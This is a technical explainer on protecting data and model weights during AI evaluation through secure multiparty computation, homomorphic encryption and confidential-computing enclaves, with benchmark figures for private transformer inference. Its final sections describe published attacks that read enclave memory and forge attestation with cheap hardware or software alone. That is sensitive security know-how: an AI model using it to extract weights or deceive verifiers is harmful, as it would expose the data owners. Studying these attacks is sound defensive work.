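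Non-linear steps, which involve more than adding and multiplying, are harder still. A neural network repeatedly checks whether a number is above zero, and a server cannot compute this from its own piece because the answer depends on the digits carried when the pieces are added together. Seo and colleagues list the communication each operation requires in CrypTen, a widely used software library for multiparty computation. Addition takes no rounds of messages. Multiplying by a layer of weights takes a fixed number of rounds, though the amount of data grows with the square of the layer's width. A comparison takes more rounds when the number has more binary digits. For softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, the number of rounds depends on how closely the software approximates it.

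### Matching two lists

Private set intersection lets A and B find the suspicious network addresses that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Scrambling the lists with a public function and comparing the results would protect very little, because the older address format that much of the internet still uses has only about four billion addresses. B could scramble all of them and look up A's entries.

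One of the oldest protocols prevents this by giving each party a secret key:

1. Both parties use the same public function to turn each address into a number h.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power a, keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number, and sends the results to B.
3. B raises what it has received to its own secret power b and returns the results in the same order. It also sends its own numbers raised to the power b, in shuffled order.
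4. A raises B's numbers to the power a and looks for values that appear on both lists.

An address on both lists produces the same value on each, because (hᵃ)ᵇ equals (hᵇ)ᵃ. For example, let the prime be 23, h be 4, A's key be 3 and B's key be 5. A computes 4³ = 64, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 18. B then computes 18⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3. Likewise, B computes 4⁵ = 1,024 and sends the remainder, 12, and A computes 12³, which also leaves 3. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the keys.

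A learns which entries match and how long B's list is. B learns the length of A's list, and learns the matches only if A passes them on. Other protocols use oblivious transfer, a building block that Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. A sender offers two messages and the receiver obtains one, but the sender doesn't learn which one and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

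The dictionary attack on clean rooms also works here, though capping the length of each list limits the damage. With three developers, running the protocol separately for each pair would also reveal which entries each pair shares. A group that wants to reveal only the entries common to all three therefore needs a version designed for several parties.

### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption replaces most of the messages with computation. Zeng and colleagues summarize it as f(Enc(x)) = Enc(f(x)), meaning that a calculation on the encrypted input gives the encrypted result. An evaluator could encrypt a question and send it to A. A's server would run the model on the question without reading it, then return an encrypted answer that only the evaluator could decrypt. A's weights would never leave its machines.

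Homomorphic schemes mainly offer addition and multiplication, so programmers have to replace softmax and similar steps with polynomials. CryptoNets, an early system, took 250 seconds to classify a batch of 4,096 images of handwritten digits. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, a 2026 paper on language models, handles prompts of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) by encrypting only the sensitive part. This would suit a document with one confidential paragraph better than a test whose questions are all secret.

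The three developers could also compute their total with homomorphic encryption. Each would encrypt its count with the same public key, and anyone could then add the encrypted counts. But whoever held the matching secret key could decrypt the individual counts. In SCRAM, each company had its own key, which guarded against this risk.

### Running a language model in pieces

Testing A's model on an evaluator's secret questions is a joint computation in which the evaluator supplies the prompts and A supplies the weights. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the model's layers, which takes billions of multiplications with non-linear steps in between. On ordinary hardware, the multiplications take most of the time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains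 that under cryptography the non-linear steps take most of the time instead.

*Puma* (2023) presented a system that ran LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), across three servers. It assumed that the servers were semi-honest and did not collude. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check AI services, the system was the first tested on a model of that size and took about five minutes per token.

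*SIGMA*, by Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, reduces the delay with function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, into pieces. Before the calculation starts, a dealer prepares a pair of single-use keys for each comparison and gives one to each of two servers. The servers add a random mask to the number being tested and reveal the result. Each server then applies its key to the masked number and gets a piece of the answer without any further messages.

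SIGMA has a separate hand-written procedure for each kind of non-linear step. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) replaced these procedures with a compiler that reduces every such step to the same two operations. One makes all the necessary comparisons, and the other looks up the coefficients of a simple polynomial. They ran both systems on the same pair of workstation graphics processors (GPUs), one for each server.

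| Model | Parameters | Input length (tokens) | SIGMA | FuseFSS | Data sent by each server (FuseFSS) | Single-use key material (FuseFSS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 128 | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 128 | 1.42 s | 1.07 s | 0.78 GB | 11.9 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | not reported | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | not reported | 160 GB |

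These times cover one pass and exclude key preparation. FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA on the smaller models but at most 1.22 times as fast on the LLaMA models, probably because large multiplications, which both systems handle the same way, take up more of the total time. If each token of a 500-token answer from LLaMA-7B needed a full pass, the answer would take 74 minutes and use up 67 terabytes of keys. Systems that store intermediate results between tokens can do better, and several groups began building encrypted versions of that technique in 2026.

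Ma and colleagues assume two semi-honest, non-colluding servers and a dealer. They also treat the model's weights as public unless they state otherwise. A test of A's closed model would require hidden weights, which their method supports, but the multiplications then need more communication.

If A ran one server and the evaluator the other, collusion would not be a concern, because it would require each side to give away its own secret. They would still need a dealer both trusted, or a slower protocol without one. Ma and colleagues also warn that private inference could make it harder to monitor a model for abuse, because the provider can no longer read the prompts.

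### The slowdown from arithmetic and distance

Seo and colleagues measured the slowdown caused by the arithmetic alone. They ran six small neural networks, with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters, in CrypTen as a single process on a laptop. The test had no second party or network connection, so it protected nobody's data, but the models still ran roughly 50 to 200 times slower than normal. The largest took 411 milliseconds per image instead of 3.4. These figures are a minimum for CrypTen and do not apply to large language models or to systems that use GPUs and function secret sharing.

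Adding parties and moving them farther apart slowed the computation further. With three servers in the same Stockholm data-centre zone, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, took 6 seconds per image. This rose to 44 seconds with the servers in London, Paris and Stockholm, and to about six minutes with them in South Africa, Sweden and South Korea. The servers were small rented machines with 1 GB of memory. Stronger ones would have shortened the calculation but not the time messages took to travel between them. Seo and colleagues assume that the parties are semi-honest and that at least one does not collude, the same conditions that protect the three developers' sum.

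FuseFSS has this problem too. Its time of 1.15 seconds for BERT-base was measured on two GPUs at the same site. Ma and colleagues project 9.9 seconds over a long-distance connection of 400 MB per second.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

Das and colleagues audited 62 systems, published between 2022 and 2026, for running language models and similar networks privately. They compared every pair on eight points, including what the system protects, whom the user has to trust, which model it ran and what overhead was counted. In 395 of the 1,891 pairs, the two systems had run comparable workloads, but only one pair matched on all eight points, because the builders of one system had reimplemented the other. Even those two papers differ on whether to count the user's preparation time.

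The most common conflict was over trust assumptions, with the two systems in 1,422 pairs assuming different kinds of attacker or different sets of parties. Ma and colleagues encountered this when they ran two rival systems on their own machines. One, BumbleBee, took 290 seconds to run BERT on 128 tokens, which makes FuseFSS look about 250 times faster. They did not claim that speedup, because BumbleBee ran on CPUs instead of GPUs and uses a different kind of protocol. Their comparison with SIGMA is more reliable because the hardware, models and assumptions were the same.

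Of the 62 systems, 49 protect both the input and the model, as a test with secrets on both sides requires. However, 55 assume semi-honest parties, and only four are designed to withstand malicious ones. A developer with a commercial interest in the result might not deserve that much trust.

The audit also found that the models run under secure computation have stopped getting larger. The largest conventional model run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record SIGMA set in 2024, while the largest public models have more than a trillion. One group reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the calculation.

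### Faster systems that need public weights

Some newer systems handle much larger models, but only if the weights are public. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets a user hand most of the work to an untrusted server. The user adds a random mask to each input, the server multiplies the masked input by the weights, and the user removes the mask's contribution from the result. Doing this quickly requires tables precomputed from the weights, and anyone who had the tables could work out the weights. An evaluator could use Maverick to run an open model on somebody else's hardware, but A could not use it to let a rival test a closed model.

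Maverick also reaches its most striking speed without privacy. A laptop or desktop can get 7 to 33 tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 in a mode that checks the server's work but lets the server read the prompt. The private mode needs a very fast connection, so Merbaum and colleagues tested it in a setting where a trusted GPU passes work to an untrusted one beside it. In that test, the private mode produced tokens from a 72-billion-parameter model 10 to 12 times as fast as the competing system MOSAIC, not counting the time to prepare the masks. MOSAIC does hide the weights from the untrusted GPUs, but it relies on a trusted GPU and does not check the results.

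*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports speeds 11 to 14 times those of SIGMA for a protocol that can run the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The protocol withstands two malicious servers as long as they do not collude. It also requires open weights.

Public weights help small models too. The winning entry in one track of the 2026 iDASH privacy competition predicts how a secret drug will interact with a known protein in under 10 milliseconds. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains that the designers chose a model that does most of its computation on the public protein and very little on the secret drug. They also relied on a trusted dealer and semi-honest parties. A secret test of a closed language model can't shift computation to public data in this way, because both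 the questions and the weights have to stay hidden.

### What a current model would cost

Das and colleagues extrapolated the published measurements of four existing systems to estimate what each would need for larger models. All four systems assume semi-honest parties. NEXUS, the only one based purely on homomorphic encryption, gets its speed by handling 32 requests at once. For a single request, it would need about 23 hours per token with a 405-billion-parameter model.

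| System | Parties who must not collude | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| Puma | three servers | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | none beyond user and provider | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS, 32 requests at once | none beyond user and provider | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |

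Puma's 164 seconds is lower than the usual five minutes because it excludes the time to process the prompt. SIGMA's figures exclude the keys. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one pass would use up about 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take around 20 minutes to send over a fast local network, ten times as long as the calculation itself.

The time a test takes therefore depends heavily on the length of its answers. At SIGMA's projected speed for 405 billion parameters, 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about four and a half days. With 500-token answers, the same test would take six years. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait, but the test would still use 4.9 terabytes of keys for every token. The developer would also have to agree, because *From Models to Services* notes that none of these methods works unless the provider runs the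 protocol.

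## How secure enclaves work and what they cost

A secure enclave could compute the three developers' total at close to normal speed because it would add the plain numbers instead of random-looking pieces of them, while keeping the numbers hidden from the computer's operator. The developers would not need their own servers or a dealer, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

An enclave can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's SGX protects a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran language models in both SGX and TDX for *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and found TDX considerably easier to work with, because standard software runs in it unchanged. But TDX adds the virtual machine's entire operating system to the trusted computing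 base, so a flaw anywhere in that operating system could expose the data. NVIDIA's GPUs work only with enclaves that hold a virtual machine.

### One computation, from start-up to deletion

Suppose the developers rent a TDX server from a cloud company and agree on a short program that adds three numbers.

A secure enclave's protection begins at the factory, where the manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. When the enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary encryption key that the cloud company's software never receives. A circuit in the processor encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, so a company employee who copied the memory would get only ciphertext. The company still decides when the enclave runs and can switch it off at any time, so the calculation isn't guaranteed to finish.

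The processor also records what it is running. Before it starts the enclave's first software, it calculates a short fingerprint of that software's exact contents, called a measurement. The first software measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system measures the adding program. These fingerprints form a chain that begins in the hardware.

A will not send its 40 until it knows that the right program is running in a real enclave. It finds out through attestation:

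1. A picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It asks the processor for a report containing the measurements, the nonce and a fingerprint of the public key.
3. A small Intel enclave on the same server signs the report with a key that Intel's certificates vouch for.
4. A checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
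5. If everything matches, A encrypts its 40 with the enclave's public key and sends it.

Without the nonce, the cloud company could replace the program and show A a report from before the change. Without the public key in the report, the company could show A a genuine enclave report but supply its own key, then read the 40 when it arrived. B and C follow the same steps with their own nonces.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *ENCLAVEX*, that releases decryption keys only after such a check. Attesting a TDX processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU together took about 1.2 seconds. This figure is favourable because the verifier ran on the same server and had already stored Intel's certificates. They also had to skip part of the verification because their Intel system was a pre-production model and their software did not recognise all of the H200's measurements.

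Schambach and colleagues were mainly concerned about an administrator entering the enclave after it has started. Many cloud companies manage their customers' programs with software called Kubernetes, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running enclave without changing the start-up measurements. The researchers therefore measure the application separately, give the keys only to it, and switch off the operating system's functions for copying a program's memory.

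After the enclave sends out the total, the developers shut it down and the processor discards the temporary key, which makes anything left in memory unreadable. If the enclave includes a GPU, the GPU also wipes its memory and deletes its keys. These steps don't protect data that have already left the enclave. If the adding program had secretly sent A's 40 to B, B would still have it, and the attestation would still have been correct.

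### Why a measurement needs a reproducible build

A measurement identifies a program without revealing what it does. For example, SHA-256, a common fingerprint function, turns "hello" into a value that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Neither value reveals the text. A can detect a change to the adding program only if it already knows the fingerprint of a version it trusts.

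A would like to get that fingerprint by reading the program's source code, compiling it (translating it into the form the machine runs) and measuring the result. Compiling the same code twice often produces slightly different files, because the compiler may insert the date or a folder name, or list files in a different order. One different byte changes the whole fingerprint. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the published instructions with the same source code gets exactly the same file. The instructions have to fix the versions of all the tools and remove details such as dates.

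With a reproducible build, A, B and C can each read the code, compile it on their own machines and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation report. Without one, they have to trust whoever compiled it. If that was B, it could have added a line that sends it everyone's figures, and the enclave would still measure and attest the altered program. The same applies to the operating system and everything else in the enclave.

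The developers could do this for the adding program and for an open-source operating system, but not for the firmware in an NVIDIA GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes as much of NVIDIA's system as outsiders can. NVIDIA has published the source code of part of its driver and of its attestation tools, but it distributes the firmware only as binary files or inside the chip, so nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild it. This firmware runs on small processors within the GPU that control start-up, manage the GPU's memory, decrypt incoming data and produce the attestation report.

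The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that it downloads from NVIDIA. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. A match proves that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA has approved, but users must still trust NVIDIA that the firmware has no mistakes or back doors.

Gu and colleagues tried to find out from outside what the firmware leaves exposed by reading every address in a 16-megabyte control area of an H100, as a malicious server owner might. With protection on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of those are for. They also examined six routes that data take between the processor and the GPU. They could not determine whether protection was complete on the route that ordinary GPU programs use, because the software is closed-source.

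### Extending the enclave to a GPU

Running A's language model on an evaluator's secret questions usually requires a GPU, unlike adding three numbers. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, and the processor blocks the GPU from reading the enclave's memory, just as it blocks the server's owner.

NVIDIA solves this with its own keys. It burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. The driver in the enclave and the firmware in the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. An H100 uses 32 keys for its main copying channels alone. The enclave verifies the GPU's attestation report before letting any program run on the GPU.

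To load A's weights, the driver encrypts them and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both the GPU and the server's owner can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Answers return the same way. The GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that could reveal what it is calculating. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a more direct route that avoids the buffer by encrypting the connection between the processor and GPU. It requires a compatible processor and a Blackwell GPU.

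NVIDIA introduced these features in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000, also has them.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's memory. Hopper does not encrypt it, and keeps the weights in readable form behind a firewall that blocks access from the rest of the machine. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that Blackwell adds memory encryption, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that Blackwell's memory is still protected only by a firewall. They cite Gu and colleagues, who studied an H100, and point out that calculations within a B300 run at almost full speed. Neither argument settles the question, since the H100 is a Hopper GPU and fast hardware could encrypt memory with little slowdown. A developer deciding whether to load its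 weights should assume that anyone who can get inside the chip's packaging can read the memory. NVIDIA does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast connections called NVLink. Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one enclave, but traffic over NVLink stays unencrypted. Blackwell has encryption hardware in the links and can protect up to eight GPUs together in one enclave or divide them among several.

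### Why measured costs range from 1% to 63%

Enclave protection barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, a company that sells enclave services, measured large matrix multiplications on a protected B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. A program can normally start many transfers at once and keep working while they run, but under protection the transfers mostly run one after another, and the program has to wait for each.

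Yin and Wang tested this with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. With 128 requests in progress, protection reduced the B300's output from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second, a loss of 26%. Nearly all the extra time came from 1,138 small copies, which each took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03.

The same workload lost only about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower GPU. Crossing takes about as long on both, but the B300 finishes everything else sooner, so the crossings make up more of the total. If a model normally needs s milliseconds for each step of its output and protection adds t, the share of throughput lost is

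t / (s + t).

In one test on a B200, the normal step (s) took 4.51 milliseconds and the delay (t) was 2.28 milliseconds, a loss of 34%. If the normal step had taken 22 milliseconds, the same delay would have caused a loss of 9%. The comparison between the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000 is approximate, because the B300 ran a newer version of vLLM and Yin and Wang ran most of the B300 tests only once.

The test with the 4.51-millisecond step comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for another vendor, Confidential.ai. They compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server with eight B200s. With the standard form of SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, protection reduced the throughput of a model with 8 billion parameters by 34 to 39%. SGLang normally copies the new tokens from each step back to the processor while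 the GPU works on the next step, but under protection the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish.

Asad and Grunseid moved this copying to a separate thread so the rest of the program could continue. The time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. They also recommend sending the GPU its commands in one bundle, because each separate command takes about 12 microseconds longer in an enclave. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long when the commands were sent separately, but only 4% longer when they were bundled.

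The two vendors trace the overhead to the same place but disagree about the details. Yin and Wang put the fixed overhead of a small copy at about 330 microseconds, which they inferred from timings because they could not observe the driver directly. Asad and Grunseid measured only 3 to 6 microseconds for encrypting a small copy and attribute the overhead to the number of commands instead. Both pairs found that software changes recovered much of the lost performance, and Yin and Wang recovered 57% of it by switching off one scheduling option. Both companies profit if customers believe that enclaves add little overhead, but they published enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

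Researchers who don't sell enclave services have mostly tested smaller models on Hopper. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in vLLM on an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. Protection reduced speed by 4 to 8%, and by less with longer prompts or more simultaneous requests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on Google's cloud. Under steady load, protection reduced speed by between 10 and 17%, measured against normal speed as in the other studies. They report 11.5 to 20.2% because they measure the gap against the slower, protected speed.

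Schambach and colleagues measured the largest loss. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. Throughput fell by 63% with the smallest batches and 35% with the largest. The formula predicts this pattern, because a fast GPU finishes each step of a small model quickly and then spends much of its time waiting. Two of the four researchers work for a company that sells enclave software.

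| Study | GPUs | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | one H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B | 10–17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | one H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM, short prompts | 35–63% |
| Yin and Wang | one RTX Pro 6000 | Qwen3.6 27B, vLLM | about 10% |
| Yin and Wang | one B300 | Qwen3.6 27B, newer vLLM | 26% |
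| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3 8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, modified SGLang | about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 229B, modified SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 229B, modified SGLang | about 3% |

The formula does not explain every difference. Chrapek and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, but Wang and colleagues measured about twice the slowdown. The two clouds use different processors, and Wang and colleagues did not look for the cause of the slowdown. An evaluator should measure its own workload, since a percentage from another model or software version may be wrong by a factor of ten.

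Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a slowdown that better software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced the speed of bulk transfers between B200s by 11 to 18%. The effect on a whole test depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. On eight GPUs, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3% of its speed when it wrote answers of 2,048 tokens, but 14% when it wrote only 256, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt. Training, which requires constant exchanges, took 11 to 13% longer in the standard 16-bit format.

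Loading a model also takes longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load one with 120 billion parameters using vLLM's default method. They reduced this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several protected channels at once. Small models may not need a GPU at all. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on Intel processors under TDX at a loss of 5 to 11%. They found that a protected GPU could cost twice as much per token for small batches.

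All these losses are tiny compared with the slowdown from secure multiparty computation, which was projected to take six years to generate 500-token answers to 1,000 questions on a 405-billion-parameter model. Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in an enclave on eight B200s at about 770 tokens per second, a rate that would produce the same 500,000 tokens in 11 minutes. The comparison favors the enclave because the Qwen model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference.

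### How large a model fits

An enclave confined to one server can only hold a model that fits in the memory of that server's GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, or about 1.46 terabytes on eight. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and leave room for the working data of many requests. The B300s that Yin and Wang tested had about 2.3 terabytes in total.

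A larger model has to run on several servers, and the protection severely slows data transfer between them. GPUs in different servers normally send data directly to each other over the network. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so the data have to pass through both servers' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for this route on Hopper GPUs, compared with 40 without protection. Asad and Grunseid expect the same problem on Blackwell GPUs but did not measure it.

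Attestation also covers less when several enclaves share a server. On Hopper, one customer gets all the GPUs and switches, and the attestation covers both. On a B300 server, the owner runs software called Fabric Manager, which divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and programs the switches between them. Each customer can attest its own enclave and GPUs and can see whether the connections are working. But Yin and Wang point out that a customer cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager is running or where the switches will send its data. Encryption on the links should limit what a misrouted message reveals, but A and the evaluator would still be relying on the server's owner for part of the system, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

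In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these limits at a workshop run by two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Amean Asad spoke there about workarounds, and published the B200 measurements with Grunseid the following month.

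Those measurements are consistent with the workshop's conclusion but narrow its scope. Anyone with a server of eight B200s can run a model of several hundred billion parameters in an enclave with little overhead, and a model of a trillion parameters should fit. Three terabytes of weights would not fit even on eight B300s. Slow connections between servers still rule out training the largest models in enclaves, because that takes thousands of GPUs spread across many servers.

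Newer hardware may remove the memory limit. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which one protected domain covers 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. According to AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, the rack's GPUs have 20.7 terabytes of memory in total, enough for weights several times larger than those the workshop considered. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported in June 2026 that production had begun. NVIDIA promises close to normal speed, but Asad and Grunseid measured systems with at most eight GPUs, and encrypted links slow the system more when the GPUs exchange more data.

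## How secure enclaves have been broken

An enclave computes on decrypted data, so the safety of its secrets depends on the hardware protecting them. Researchers broke those protections several times in 2025 and 2026, in some cases with equipment that cost less than $200. When an attack required opening the machine, the manufacturers usually replied that they had never claimed to protect against it.

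### What the manufacturers promise

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, describes three promises. The first two are that even the hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines, cannot read the enclave's memory or change it unnoticed. The third is attestation. Intel makes similar promises for TDX.

The guide also lists what AMD does not protect against. A cloud company can still stop the enclave and may learn something from side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a step takes. AMD also does not protect customers from bugs in their own programs or from physical attacks on a running machine, such as fitting a device to the connection between the processor and its memory.

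AMD therefore designed the enclave to protect data from whoever runs the server's software, but it relies on whoever owns the building to keep the server physically secure. One cloud company usually does both jobs. If B hacked the company's control software, the enclave should still keep A's 40 secret, but AMD makes no such promise if B bribed a technician to open the server.

### Cheap attacks on memory

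*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the compromise behind this weakness. Older versions of Intel's SGX, for personal computers, encrypted memory thoroughly but covered at most 512 megabytes. To cover a terabyte on a server, Intel switched to a lighter method that always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can therefore see when data repeats, which may be enough to work out a secret.

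In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server memory. The first, Battering RAM, used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. With access to the motherboard, the researchers could read and corrupt protected data on Intel and AMD servers that use DDR4, an older type of memory.

WireTap also affected DDR4, but it obtained the key an Intel server uses to sign its attestation reports. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the equipment cost under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the researchers had the key within 45 minutes.

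The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, then extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called the new attack TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, on second-hand parts that a hobbyist could assemble. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has. The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that still had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside an enclave, despite a feature that AMD had added to counter attacks of this kind.

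These devices observed DDR5 memory traffic without altering it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that $159 of parts is enough to interfere with it. Server enclaves lack a guarantee called freshness, so the processor can tell that data are encrypted but not whether they are the latest version. The DDRop attack makes the processor accept old data as current. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and does the rest in software.

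On Intel's TDX, the researchers copied a protected virtual machine's memory in readable form, then restored its original state so that its owner would notice nothing. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that they had shown the memory attack only in TDX's default mode. TDX also has an optional stricter mode, but it does not prevent the forged attestation.

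### Attacks by software alone

Other attacks break security promises that AMD does make. *Mior* (2026) presented a way for a malicious hypervisor to read and change an AMD enclave's memory, or to forge valid attestation reports, without physical access to the machine. *SKYFALL* recovered data from AMD enclaves by exploiting gaps in the fixes for an earlier family of attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), also using only software, extracted the root secret behind a chip's attestation keys on Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. Anyone with that secret can forge reports for the chip, so the three developers should refuse attestations from Milan chips.

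| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | machine and its software | under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | protected data, and the ability to corrupt them |
| WireTap (2025) | machine and its software | under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | machine and its software | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD |
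| DDRop (2026) | one brief visit, and the software | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | on TDX, protected data and forged attestation |
| Mior (2026) | software only | none | AMD SEV-SNP | protected data and forged attestation |
| Skyfall (2026) | software only | none | AMD SEV-SNP | protected data |

Side channels are another risk. The research tool TDXRay traces which parts of memory a TDX enclave uses, which can give clues about the data. In a notice also titled *TDXRay*, about possible effects on its own chips, AMD says all the tool's techniques are known and out of scope.

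### What a stolen attestation key allows

Reading A's count from an enclave gives B one number for one quarter, but a stolen attestation key lets B forge attestation reports. Suppose B runs an ordinary program on its own server that signs reports with the stolen Intel key. When A sends a nonce, the program returns a report with the right nonce, the right measurements and a valid signature. A finds nothing wrong and sends its count of 40, which B reads.

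B never has to touch the server the developers agreed on, as long as it can get A to connect to B's own server. It can repeat this with any participant and any dataset until somebody discovers the theft and Intel revokes the key. Nothing in the attestation report would expose B, because the key came from a machine in good standing.

The problem also affects NVIDIA's GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's test system, a user checks reports from both the Intel processor and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running the work without any protection. One of the programs they attacked was a front end for a language model, built with software from Phala, the company that employs Yin and Wang. A developer deceived this way would load its model's weights onto an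 ordinary computer, believing them safe.

One broken enclave can also expose data held in others. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, used the same master key in all its operators' enclaves. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one operator's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the whole network. Developers who pool data regularly could limit this damage by using new keys for each analysis.

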